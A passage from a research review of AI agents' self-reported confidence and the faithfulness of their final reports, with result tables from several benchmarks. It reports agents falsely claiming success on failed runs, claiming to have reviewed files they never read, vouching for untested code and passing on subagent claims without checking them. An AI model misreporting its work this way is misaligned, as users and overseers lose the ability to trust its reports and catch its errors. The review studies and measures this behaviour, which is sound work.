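Most of this evidence comes from single questions with a known answer. Pandey and colleagues did not test their method on programming or open-ended questions, and Wang and colleagues note that agent tasks may require longer text.

An agent can also settle its doubts by using a tool. It might write "maybe the configuration file is missing", list the folder's contents and find the file. The hedge stays in the transcript after the doubt is settled. A long run may contain dozens of traces like this, so counting every hedge could mainly measure how many possibilities the agent investigated. Counting only the hedges in the last trace would avoid this problem, but would miss an early doubt that the agent never resolved. To adapt these methods to agents, researchers would need to track which doubts later tool results settled.

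## Confidence that agents state when asked during and after a task

An agent's unprompted wording reflects courtesy, habit and genre as well as confidence. Asking the agent for its chance of success as a percentage removes some of these influences. This elicited confidence is the natural comparison for unprompted wording because it shows how much the agent can tell about its own success. If the percentages separate successful runs from failed ones but the agent's reports don't, the agent could be more candid. If neither does, more candid wording won't help much until the agent gets better at judging its own work.

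An agent's report can include details that a percentage leaves out, such as "I couldn't run the tests," which shows the reader what to check. But researchers can get a percentage for every run, whereas reports often contain no hedges.

### Asking a second copy of the model

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. They then showed the task and the finished patch (the proposed code changes) to a second agent running the same model, rather than asking the agent that had written the code. This reviewer estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read and search files but not run code or tests. Another reviewer made an estimate before any work began, using only the task and the existing code.

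| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | AUROC before | Average estimate after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 61% | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, which Kaddour and colleagues call agentic overconfidence. Subtracting about 40 points from every estimate could correct for this, but a reader still wouldn't know which patches to check, because the estimates for good and bad patches were so similar. The AUROCs are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's reviews of finished patches runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

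Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, a reviewer gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. A second reviewer, who saw a sensible-looking patch, gave 82%, but the patch failed.

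In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's. Gemini was also more confident in GPT's patches (91%) than in its own (72%), so favoritism toward a model's own code doesn't explain the overconfidence. Both models may have been responding partly to quality, since GPT had solved more of the 100 tasks.

### Falling confidence during the run

Kaddour and colleagues also had a copy of the model read the unfinished run after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, while GPT's fell from 67% to 63% and then to 47%. Confidence fell in successful runs too, and the averages for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other, so a drop was not a reliable warning of failure.

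Claude's estimates fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception. Its estimates also fell, but their AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

GPT's estimates became better calibrated but no more useful for choosing which runs to stop. Between the first and last checks, the gap between its average estimate and its true success rate shrank from 32 points to 12 because GPT lowered its estimates for every run, but AUROC was 0.53 both times.

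### Asking for bugs

In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points, depending on the model. Lower estimates are bound to look better calibrated when most patches fail, so the researchers checked whether the estimates had fallen further for failed patches than for successful ones.

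| Model | Drop for successful patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug search only shifted the stated confidence. A statistical correction based on known outcomes reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, the search may have added real signal, but the difference between the two drops could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

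In one example where searching for bugs helped, a patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra book identifier. The ordinary reviewer found that the patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it a 25% chance. The patch failed. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

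### Asking the agent doing the work

The confidence that agents stated when asked was much more informative in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested five open-weight models on two sets of web-research questions, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and on expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could search the web and read pages, and they attempted each question eight times. Each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

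At the final step, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 across the 15 combinations of model and question set. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four measures based on word probabilities had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

A rule that treats any final confidence below 90% as a predicted failure would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged would have failed. Applied to the confidence stated halfway through, the same rule would flag nearly every run, and only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs.

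The agents were still overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but about a third of the runs succeeded. Their final confidence was useful for deciding which answers to trust more, but not as an estimate of the probability of success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents' self-reported confidence.

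The wording of the prompt could have made early confidence a weaker predictor of the outcome. In the main experiment, the prompt asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, and an agent can be sure of that without expecting to answer the whole question. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts with one of the models, asking for the probability that its current path would lead to the correct final answer. Confidence was still a weak predictor early in the task and improved sharply near the end.

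### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal partly to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters whose students had won Nobel Prizes (60%), then combined the two clues (55%). This led to the right person, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. The early scores were for searches the agent later abandoned, so they provided little information about its final answer.

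The researchers found these switches using 24 text patterns that match phrases such as "let me try a different approach". When they checked 200 runs by hand, almost every flagged step was a real switch, but the patterns had missed about a quarter of the switches. The researchers found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

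If switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome, confidence should become more informative after the last switch. Li and colleagues tested this with one model on BrowseComp, grouping the questions by how often the model had answered them correctly:

| Questions | Answered correctly | AUROC one step before last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
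| Medium | 50% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 91% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Difficulty alone can't explain the improvement, because it appears within each group. But steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, and this comparison doesn't separate those two effects. Early confidence was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where switches were much less common.

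In a finished transcript, the phrase "let me try a different approach" helps a reader tell which earlier statements still matter. A confident "this must be the right person" before the phrase may refer to someone the agent later ruled out. The phrase is less helpful during the run, because the agent may switch again.

Path switching also affects how a developer should use confidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) designed a system that makes an agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence drops below a threshold. Li and colleagues compared this with restarting the whole task after a low final score. Restarting produced more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets they tested. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues also found that reconsidering often raised confidence more in runs that failed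 than in runs that succeeded.

### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in AUROC, 0.85 for research questions and 0.55 for code, might simply mean that agents are worse at judging code. Three more sets of results help test this. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues measured agents' confidence in simulated household tasks and online shopping. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, asked question-answering agents for their confidence. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, had two models read other agents' finished transcripts and estimate whether each run had succeeded.

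| Study | Tasks | Who gave the estimate | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Code changes | Copy of the model, shown the patch | 0.51–0.58 |
| King and colleagues | Code, business and skill-based tasks | Separate model, shown the transcript | 0.50–0.66 |
| Li and colleagues | Research and expert questions | Acting agent | 0.74–0.92 |
| Li and colleagues | Command-line tasks | Acting agent | 0.79–0.87 |
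| Zhang, Choubey and colleagues | Household tasks and shopping | Acting agent | 0.86–0.91 |
| Zhang, Xiong and Wu | Factual and expert questions | Acting agent | 0.59–0.66 |

Results from TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, suggest that code isn't the problem. Three of the models in Li and colleagues' study judged their finished work on these tasks about as well as they judged their research answers. Their confidence halfway through was also more informative than on research tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. The researchers attribute this to commands changing files, which makes an approach harder to abandon than a web search. Agents did switch approaches less often on TerminalBench, in 50% of runs compared with 87% on BrowseComp.

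The acting agent usually gave better estimates than a separate model, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to who gave the estimate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu's acting agents reached only 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam, while Li and colleagues' agents reached at least 0.74 on questions from the same test. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also asked acting agents to estimate their chances of success, using SWE-bench Verified. Only four of their ten models were significantly better at judging their chances after submitting a solution than at the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

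An acting agent may also be the worse judge. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to.

A small experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. An outside model read one agent's BrowseComp runs and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, the outside model predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did (AUROC 0.68 against 0.56), but at the end the agent's confidence was the better predictor (0.93 against 0.81). The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of doing the task, because the outside model was a different model from the agent and answered a different question.

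The third possible explanation is how easily the agent can check its result. An agent with a candidate for the headmaster question can look up whether he taught a Nobel laureate and became an ambassador. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had to judge a patch against tests they could neither see nor run. In Li and colleagues' data, average final AUROC was 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where an agent often can't look up an answer to confirm it. The lower score on Humanity's Last Exam fits the explanation, although it is still far above the code reviewers' scores.

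*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar problem in business software, where the agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The software raised an error if the agent's code used a wrong field name, but not if the code broke a company policy. The agent could therefore tell that its code had run without knowing whether its solution was right.

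An agent can be confident and wrong about an outcome that it could have checked but didn't. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including versions of GPT-6.1 and Claude 5.5, on simulated household tasks in which actions sometimes silently failed. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop a piece of bread it was supposed to eat. The model saw its empty hand, concluded that it had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view on the floor.

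After each task, Yang and colleagues' agents listed the requirements they had met and stated their confidence that the list was correct. That confidence separated correct lists from incorrect ones with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.86. Under this measure, unlike the others, an agent that correctly reports a failure with 95% confidence counts as right. The results show that recent models' confidence can be a fair guide to whether their own reports are reliable, even though the agents still overestimated how much they had completed.

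Some failures may also be easy to recognize. Li and colleagues' agents could make at most 80 tool calls, and an agent that runs out of calls before finding an answer has an obvious reason for low confidence. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers, by contrast, judged finished patches. King and colleagues chose harder problems, which removes some of the easy cases that would raise AUROC.

How easily the work can be checked seems to be the best-supported explanation, and the choice of judge is a plausible second factor. An experiment could settle this by having the acting agent and a copy of it rate the same runs, with and without permission to run tests.

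### Calibrating from the whole run

A third approach estimates confidence from the whole run, not just the agent's final number. Simply combining the confidence of individual steps doesn't work well. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be perfectly calibrated on every step without being calibrated on the task.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident in each of ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and needs all ten to succeed. If mistakes occur independently, it completes the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If all the mistakes fall in the same 5% of runs, it completes the task 95% of the time. The agent's confidence in each step is equally accurate in both cases.

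How scores from different steps are combined also matters. In the household tasks tested by Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, the basic agent's last confidence score had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for its average score and 0.67 for its lowest. A low early score may reflect a doubt that the agent later resolved, and counting hesitation words has the same problem.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu's method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, doesn't use stated confidence. It starts from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, and summarizes them in 48 numbers. These describe how the probabilities changed between steps, how much they varied within a step, what they were at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A simple statistical model then learns from runs with known outcomes how much weight to give each number:

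confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)

Here each x is one of the 48 numbers, each w is its learned weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. One version of the method drops the less useful numbers, and it gave these results:

| Questions | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, whole run | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, whole run |
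|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration improved greatly while AUROC hardly changed. A method trained on known outcomes can learn that success is rare and lower all its estimates, much as the bug search lowered GPT's. The stated percentages involved no such training, so comparing calibration errors favors the new method. The gains in AUROC on the other two sets are better evidence that the run contains information missing from the agent's stated number.

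The calibrator's learned weights carried over to similar tasks but not to very different ones. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked as well on another set of factual questions as one trained on those questions. On GPQA, its AUROC was only 0.63, and its calibration error was three times that of a calibrator trained on GPQA. A calibrator built on one kind of work therefore may not suit another, and the same is true of hedges.

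In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) retested Holistic Trajectory Calibration on small coding agents, where its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.80. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity, and one of these beat Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of nine model-task combinations, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 in those eight. The models seem to contain more information about their likely success than their word probabilities contain, although the study doesn't show whether they could put it into words.

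Most people who read a transcript can't see the model's word probabilities or internal activity, but King and colleagues' method uses only the text. A model splits "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, such as "the bug is gone" and "nothing else broke", and searches the transcript for evidence of each. It marks a claim as unverified if, for example, the agent gave up on running the tests. It then estimates the probability of each claim and multiplies the probabilities, so claims at 90%, 80% and 95% give 68% overall.

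With one of the two models that read the transcripts, this method reduced calibration error from 0.18 to 0.09 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.49 to 0.13 on business tasks. But AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified and rose only from 0.60 to 0.62 on the business tasks. Multiplying probabilities always lowers the final estimate, which reduces an overconfident judge's calibration error whether or not it has found the right faults.

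## Claims of success in agents' final reports

Agents write phrases like "your refund has been successfully processed" without being asked to, so these phrases show how well their ordinary wording tracks outcomes. Advani collected the largest set of these phrases from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The set covers 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check of the final database.

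### How often failed runs end with a claim of success

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contained phrases used to claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the second contained phrases used to report failure or hand off the task, such as "I cannot", "transferred to a human agent" and "shall I proceed". Advani counted a run as a false success if its message matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither. There were 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

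The rules are crude. They match "has been" even in "your request has been denied", and they count an agent's closing question, such as "shall I proceed?", as an admission of failure. A person independently labeled a sample of 200 runs, which excluded ambiguous ones, and those labels agreed with the rules for 92% of the false successes and 91% of the honest failures.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
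|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 6% |

The models differed even more than the airline and retail domains did. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A model with a high percentage could still mislead few customers if it rarely failed.

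Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but the traces Advani read mostly contained arguments that the requested action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had. Its reasoning averaged 1,274 characters in false successes, compared with 486 for the other models. This difference may reflect Qwen's usual style more than anything specific to false success, since the comparison is between models.

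In telecom, only 15 failures were false successes. The simulated customer there can also check and change the state of the phone, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change anything. An agent that wrongly announces a repair may therefore hear at once that the phone still doesn't work. Advani offers this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data and its tasks differ in other ways, such as involving troubleshooting a phone rather than issuing a refund.

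The phrase lists may also work poorly for telecom. "Your mobile data is working again" claims success but matches neither set, so the rules would classify it as ambiguous. Still, if every ambiguous telecom run were a false success, the share of false successes would rise only to about 21%, less than half the share in the other two domains.

### What a claim of success is worth

At most 93% of the agents' claims of success to customers were true. Advani searched for these claims only in failed runs and found 616. The 93% figure assumes that all 8,146 successful runs also claimed success.

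That figure sounds reassuring, but 82% of all runs succeeded anyway. The likelihood ratio separates what the claim adds from how often the agents succeed:

likelihood ratio of a claim = 100% ÷ 35.6% ≈ 2.8

The 35.6% is the share of failed runs that were false successes. A ratio of 2.8 leaves much more doubt when success is rare. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues gave it, which is odds of about 0.37. If a claim of success also multiplied the odds by 2.8 there, they would rise to about 1.04, or a probability of 51%.

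The weight also depends on the model:

| Model | Likelihood ratio | Chance a claim is true if 82% of runs succeed | Chance if 27% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7 | 97% | 74% |
| All eight models | 2.8 | 93% | 51% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 1.3 | 86% | 32% |

Every row uses the same two success rates so that the comparison is fair, although the models' real rates differ. A claim of success from Qwen3-Max-Thinking barely changes the odds that it succeeded, because most of its failures also come with such a claim.

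All these ratios are upper limits. If only 80% of successful runs contained a claim, the overall ratio would fall to about 2.2. A claim would then be true 91% of the time in Advani's data and 45% of the time at the lower success rate.

### A claim recorded as a database entry

For AppWorld, Advani used the status that agents record in a database instead of searching for phrases, and excluded the two agent designs that never recorded "fail". In the other two designs, agents recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and that status was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

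This confirms that false success is not just a product of the phrase lists. But the 75.8% is not directly comparable with the 36% in customer service, because AppWorld's yes/no field can't record ambiguous reports. Without the ambiguous runs, the customer-service figure would be 45%. The AppWorld agents also used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

In Advani's data, agents of the two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times, but 1,425 of those runs had failed, so the claim was true only 29% of the time. That is slightly above the success rate of about 24% among all runs with a recorded status. The claim's likelihood ratio was 1.3, the same as Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. By contrast, all 454 runs that the agents recorded as "fail" had failed.

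False claims made up 88% of the failures with a status on easy tasks and 70% on the hardest ones. This share also varied by app, from 65% for Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Advani suggests that a failed attempt to place an order is hard to miss, while an agent that reads through a music library and changes nothing can still plausibly treat the task as finished.

### Whether other words reveal a false claim

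To test whether the rest of a message contains signs that its claim of success is false, Advani trained three text classifiers to separate false successes from true ones. The simplest adds up a weight for each word and each pair of neighboring words. The second combines the same words in a series of decision trees, and the third is a small neural language model.

| What was new in the test | Weighted words (AUROC) | Decision trees (AUROC) | Neural model (AUROC) |
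|---|---|---|---|
| Only the runs | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| The agent's model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| The tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The domain (airline or retail) | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The scores fell on new tasks, which suggests that the classifiers had partly learned which tasks tend to fail. For example, "refund of" may identify a kind of request that agents often get wrong. The scores fell further between airline and retail, which shows that much of the useful vocabulary is specific to one domain. With 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain, the weighted-word classifier's score rose back to 0.83.

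These scores are high enough to help choose which runs to check. If the decision-tree classifier flagged a tenth of the runs, it would catch 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The AI judges that Advani tested did far worse.

However, the labels may have made the classifiers' task easier. Every false success had to contain a completion phrase and no failure phrase, but true successes weren't filtered this way. A true success might end with "I cannot waive that fee" if refusing was the correct outcome, or with "You're welcome, have a nice day", which contains neither kind of phrase. A classifier can recognize both messages as true successes from their wording alone, because the filter would have excluded them from the false successes.

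The possible advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose the wording carries no other information, and a classifier only checks whether a message passes the filter. All the false successes pass, so by the formula for a yes/no marker:

AUROC = (1 + share of true successes that don't pass) ÷ 2

If 20% of the true successes don't pass the filter, this trivial classifier scores 0.60. If 40% don't pass, it scores 0.70, matching the best result on a new domain. To score 0.83, it would need 66% not to pass. Advani did not apply the filter to the true successes, so the real share is unknown. The filter could explain most of the result on new domains, though it may not explain the whole result on new tasks.

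The classifiers did use some of this wording. The decision trees' 30 most important features include "I cannot", "to a human" and "shall I". When Advani removed all 30, AUROC fell by only 0.001. But the test used tasks that also appeared in the classifier's training data, so the classifier could still identify the task from the remaining words. Many other refusal phrases also remained.

In a second check, Advani removed the entire closing message and trained on the rest of the conversation, which gave an AUROC of 0.92. The information is therefore not confined to the closing message. The filter may still affect this result, because a conversation that ends in a refusal probably also contains earlier refusals and fewer database changes.

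The AppWorld data avoid the problem of shared wording. On new tasks there, a classifier given only the agents' sequence of software commands scored 0.95 at separating false successes from honest failures. Because all of those runs had failed, the score shows that the two kinds of failure involve different actions, such as reading data without changing it. It does not show that a classifier can tell a true claim of success from a false one.

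A fairer test would keep only the true successes that pass the filter, so that every message in the comparison claims success. Advani's rewriting experiment hints at how it might turn out. A model rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, which made all 50 runs false successes, but the decision trees gave only 10 of them a probability of false success above 50%. The rewritten messages may have differed in style from the agents' own, and the rest of each conversation still came from an honest failure. Even so, the low count suggests that the classifier had learned the features of one set of runs more than those of false claims in general.

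### Claims about work the agent skipped

An agent can also make false claims about the work it did, whether or not the result is correct. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) calls this overclaiming and measures it with a benchmark, OverclaimBench. Agents were asked to review a set of files and report the scope of their review. The five scenarios included a security audit of a billing service, a check of a collection of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fit within each model's context window.

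The researchers could find an overclaim without judging the quality of the review. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result in the transcript. This standard is lenient. In 18% of the runs that met it for every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines.

Agents left at least one file completely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). A language model compared the final report from each of these runs with the list of unread files. In 409 runs (53% of the 774), the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 213 (28%), it didn't mention the unread files. It admitted leaving files unread in the other 152 (20%).

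The models misled readers in different ways:

| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete: gap admitted | Incomplete: gap not mentioned | Incomplete: full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims far less often than the other four models, but it disclosed gaps in its work only about as often as Claude Fable 5. Grok usually didn't mention the files it hadn't read, while Fable usually claimed to have read them. A search for phrases like "I reviewed every file" would therefore find most of Fable's misleading reports but few of Grok's.

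At most 47% of the agents' claims of a full review were true, and that figure assumes they made the claim in all 366 runs where they opened every file. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

These false claims hid real problems. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each scenario, and counted how many the reports failed to mention:

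| Report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file read | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Full review falsely claimed | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Gap admitted | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so an admission was a useful warning. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, but their readers had no such warning. The misses came from the unread material rather than the claim itself, since agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 2% of the others. The figures combine scenarios of different difficulty, which may explain some of the differences between the rows.

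In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents, extra copies of the agent that share the work. Subagents increased the share of reviews that covered every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models were more likely to mislead the reader if they had used subagents, while the GPT models did so nearly every time with or without them. One possible reason for the increase is that the main agent has less direct knowledge of what its subagents did. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document Anthropic published about the model's abilities and safety tests. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

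The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers now measure false claims themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

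Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries at a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The two figures can both be right because the tests use different tasks and definitions, but a low rate on a developer's own test is not enough to trust a model's report of a long review.

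Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models, because it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. In those cases a company's instructions ask for the false statements, while most overclaims in agents' reports are unprompted, though a customer-service agent could have both problems.

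### Reports in real programming sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday work, whereas benchmarks use tasks that researchers chose, often ones that agents find hard. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. The researchers took one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its claims with the record of the agent's work up to that point.

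The researchers called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Most individual claims were faithful. The researchers also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector. Its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in its test were unfaithful.

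SWE-chat's 37% and Advani's 36% measure different things. Advani counted false claims of overall success among failed runs. The SWE-chat figure covers both successful and failed work, and it includes reports whose only error is a wrong number.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers used a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded. A claim could belong to more than one category:

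| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", when some of the page's controls still had the old design |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean", based on output the agent had filtered down to one summary line |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Blaming silent audio on one component without isolating the cause |
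| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version |

These shares describe errors that users noticed. A user who tries a feature will soon discover if it doesn't work, but may never notice a faulty explanation of why it does. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69% of all unfaithful claims.

In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request was linked to. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. "225 tests passed" would have been a true evidential, but the tests could not show where the agent had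 uploaded the work.

In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin that froze on startup and tested it with a simplified stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and assured them that it would not hang, but it froze again on the next attempt. "Should" was an accurate hedge, while the assurance went beyond the evidence. Checking the message against a word list would have found the hedge but not the unsupported assurance.

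In the 286 cases that the researchers followed, correcting a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Excluding each user's first complaint lowered the 40% only to 31%. Some of the frustration was probably with the broken software rather than the report, and some of the time went to finishing work that the agent would have had to do anyway.

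### Whether admissions are more reliable than claims

All 454 AppWorld runs that recorded "fail" had failed, but so had most of those that recorded "success". Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in *AgentSWE*, a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, when they checked 61 final reports against the agents' own records. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

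In one of the nine, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, and wrote that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, it had received feedback that both practice cases scored 5 out of 100 and that no citations matched. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program without having run that version.

The difference between 9 of 40 and 0 of 21 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by an exact test), though the reports come from only five models. It is also weak evidence about outcomes, because the researchers did not count a report as contradicted just because the finished agent failed hidden test cases. Most of the finished agents did badly on those cases, and the average score across the 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch was 11 out of 100. Many of the 31 uncontradicted claims of completion therefore probably described work that didn't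 do what the customer had asked for.

An agent that admits a problem in its final report also claims less. "I finished the parser but couldn't get the tests to pass" is hard to contradict because the agent has already admitted that the most doubtful part failed.

*CodeActionBench* provides a better test because it compares both kinds of statement with the outcome. Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, had agents control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks and hanging a mug. They tested nine combinations of model and agent software, three times on each task. An agent ended an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the final state. This is partly elicited, since the agent filled in a yes/no field. The published totals work out to these counts:

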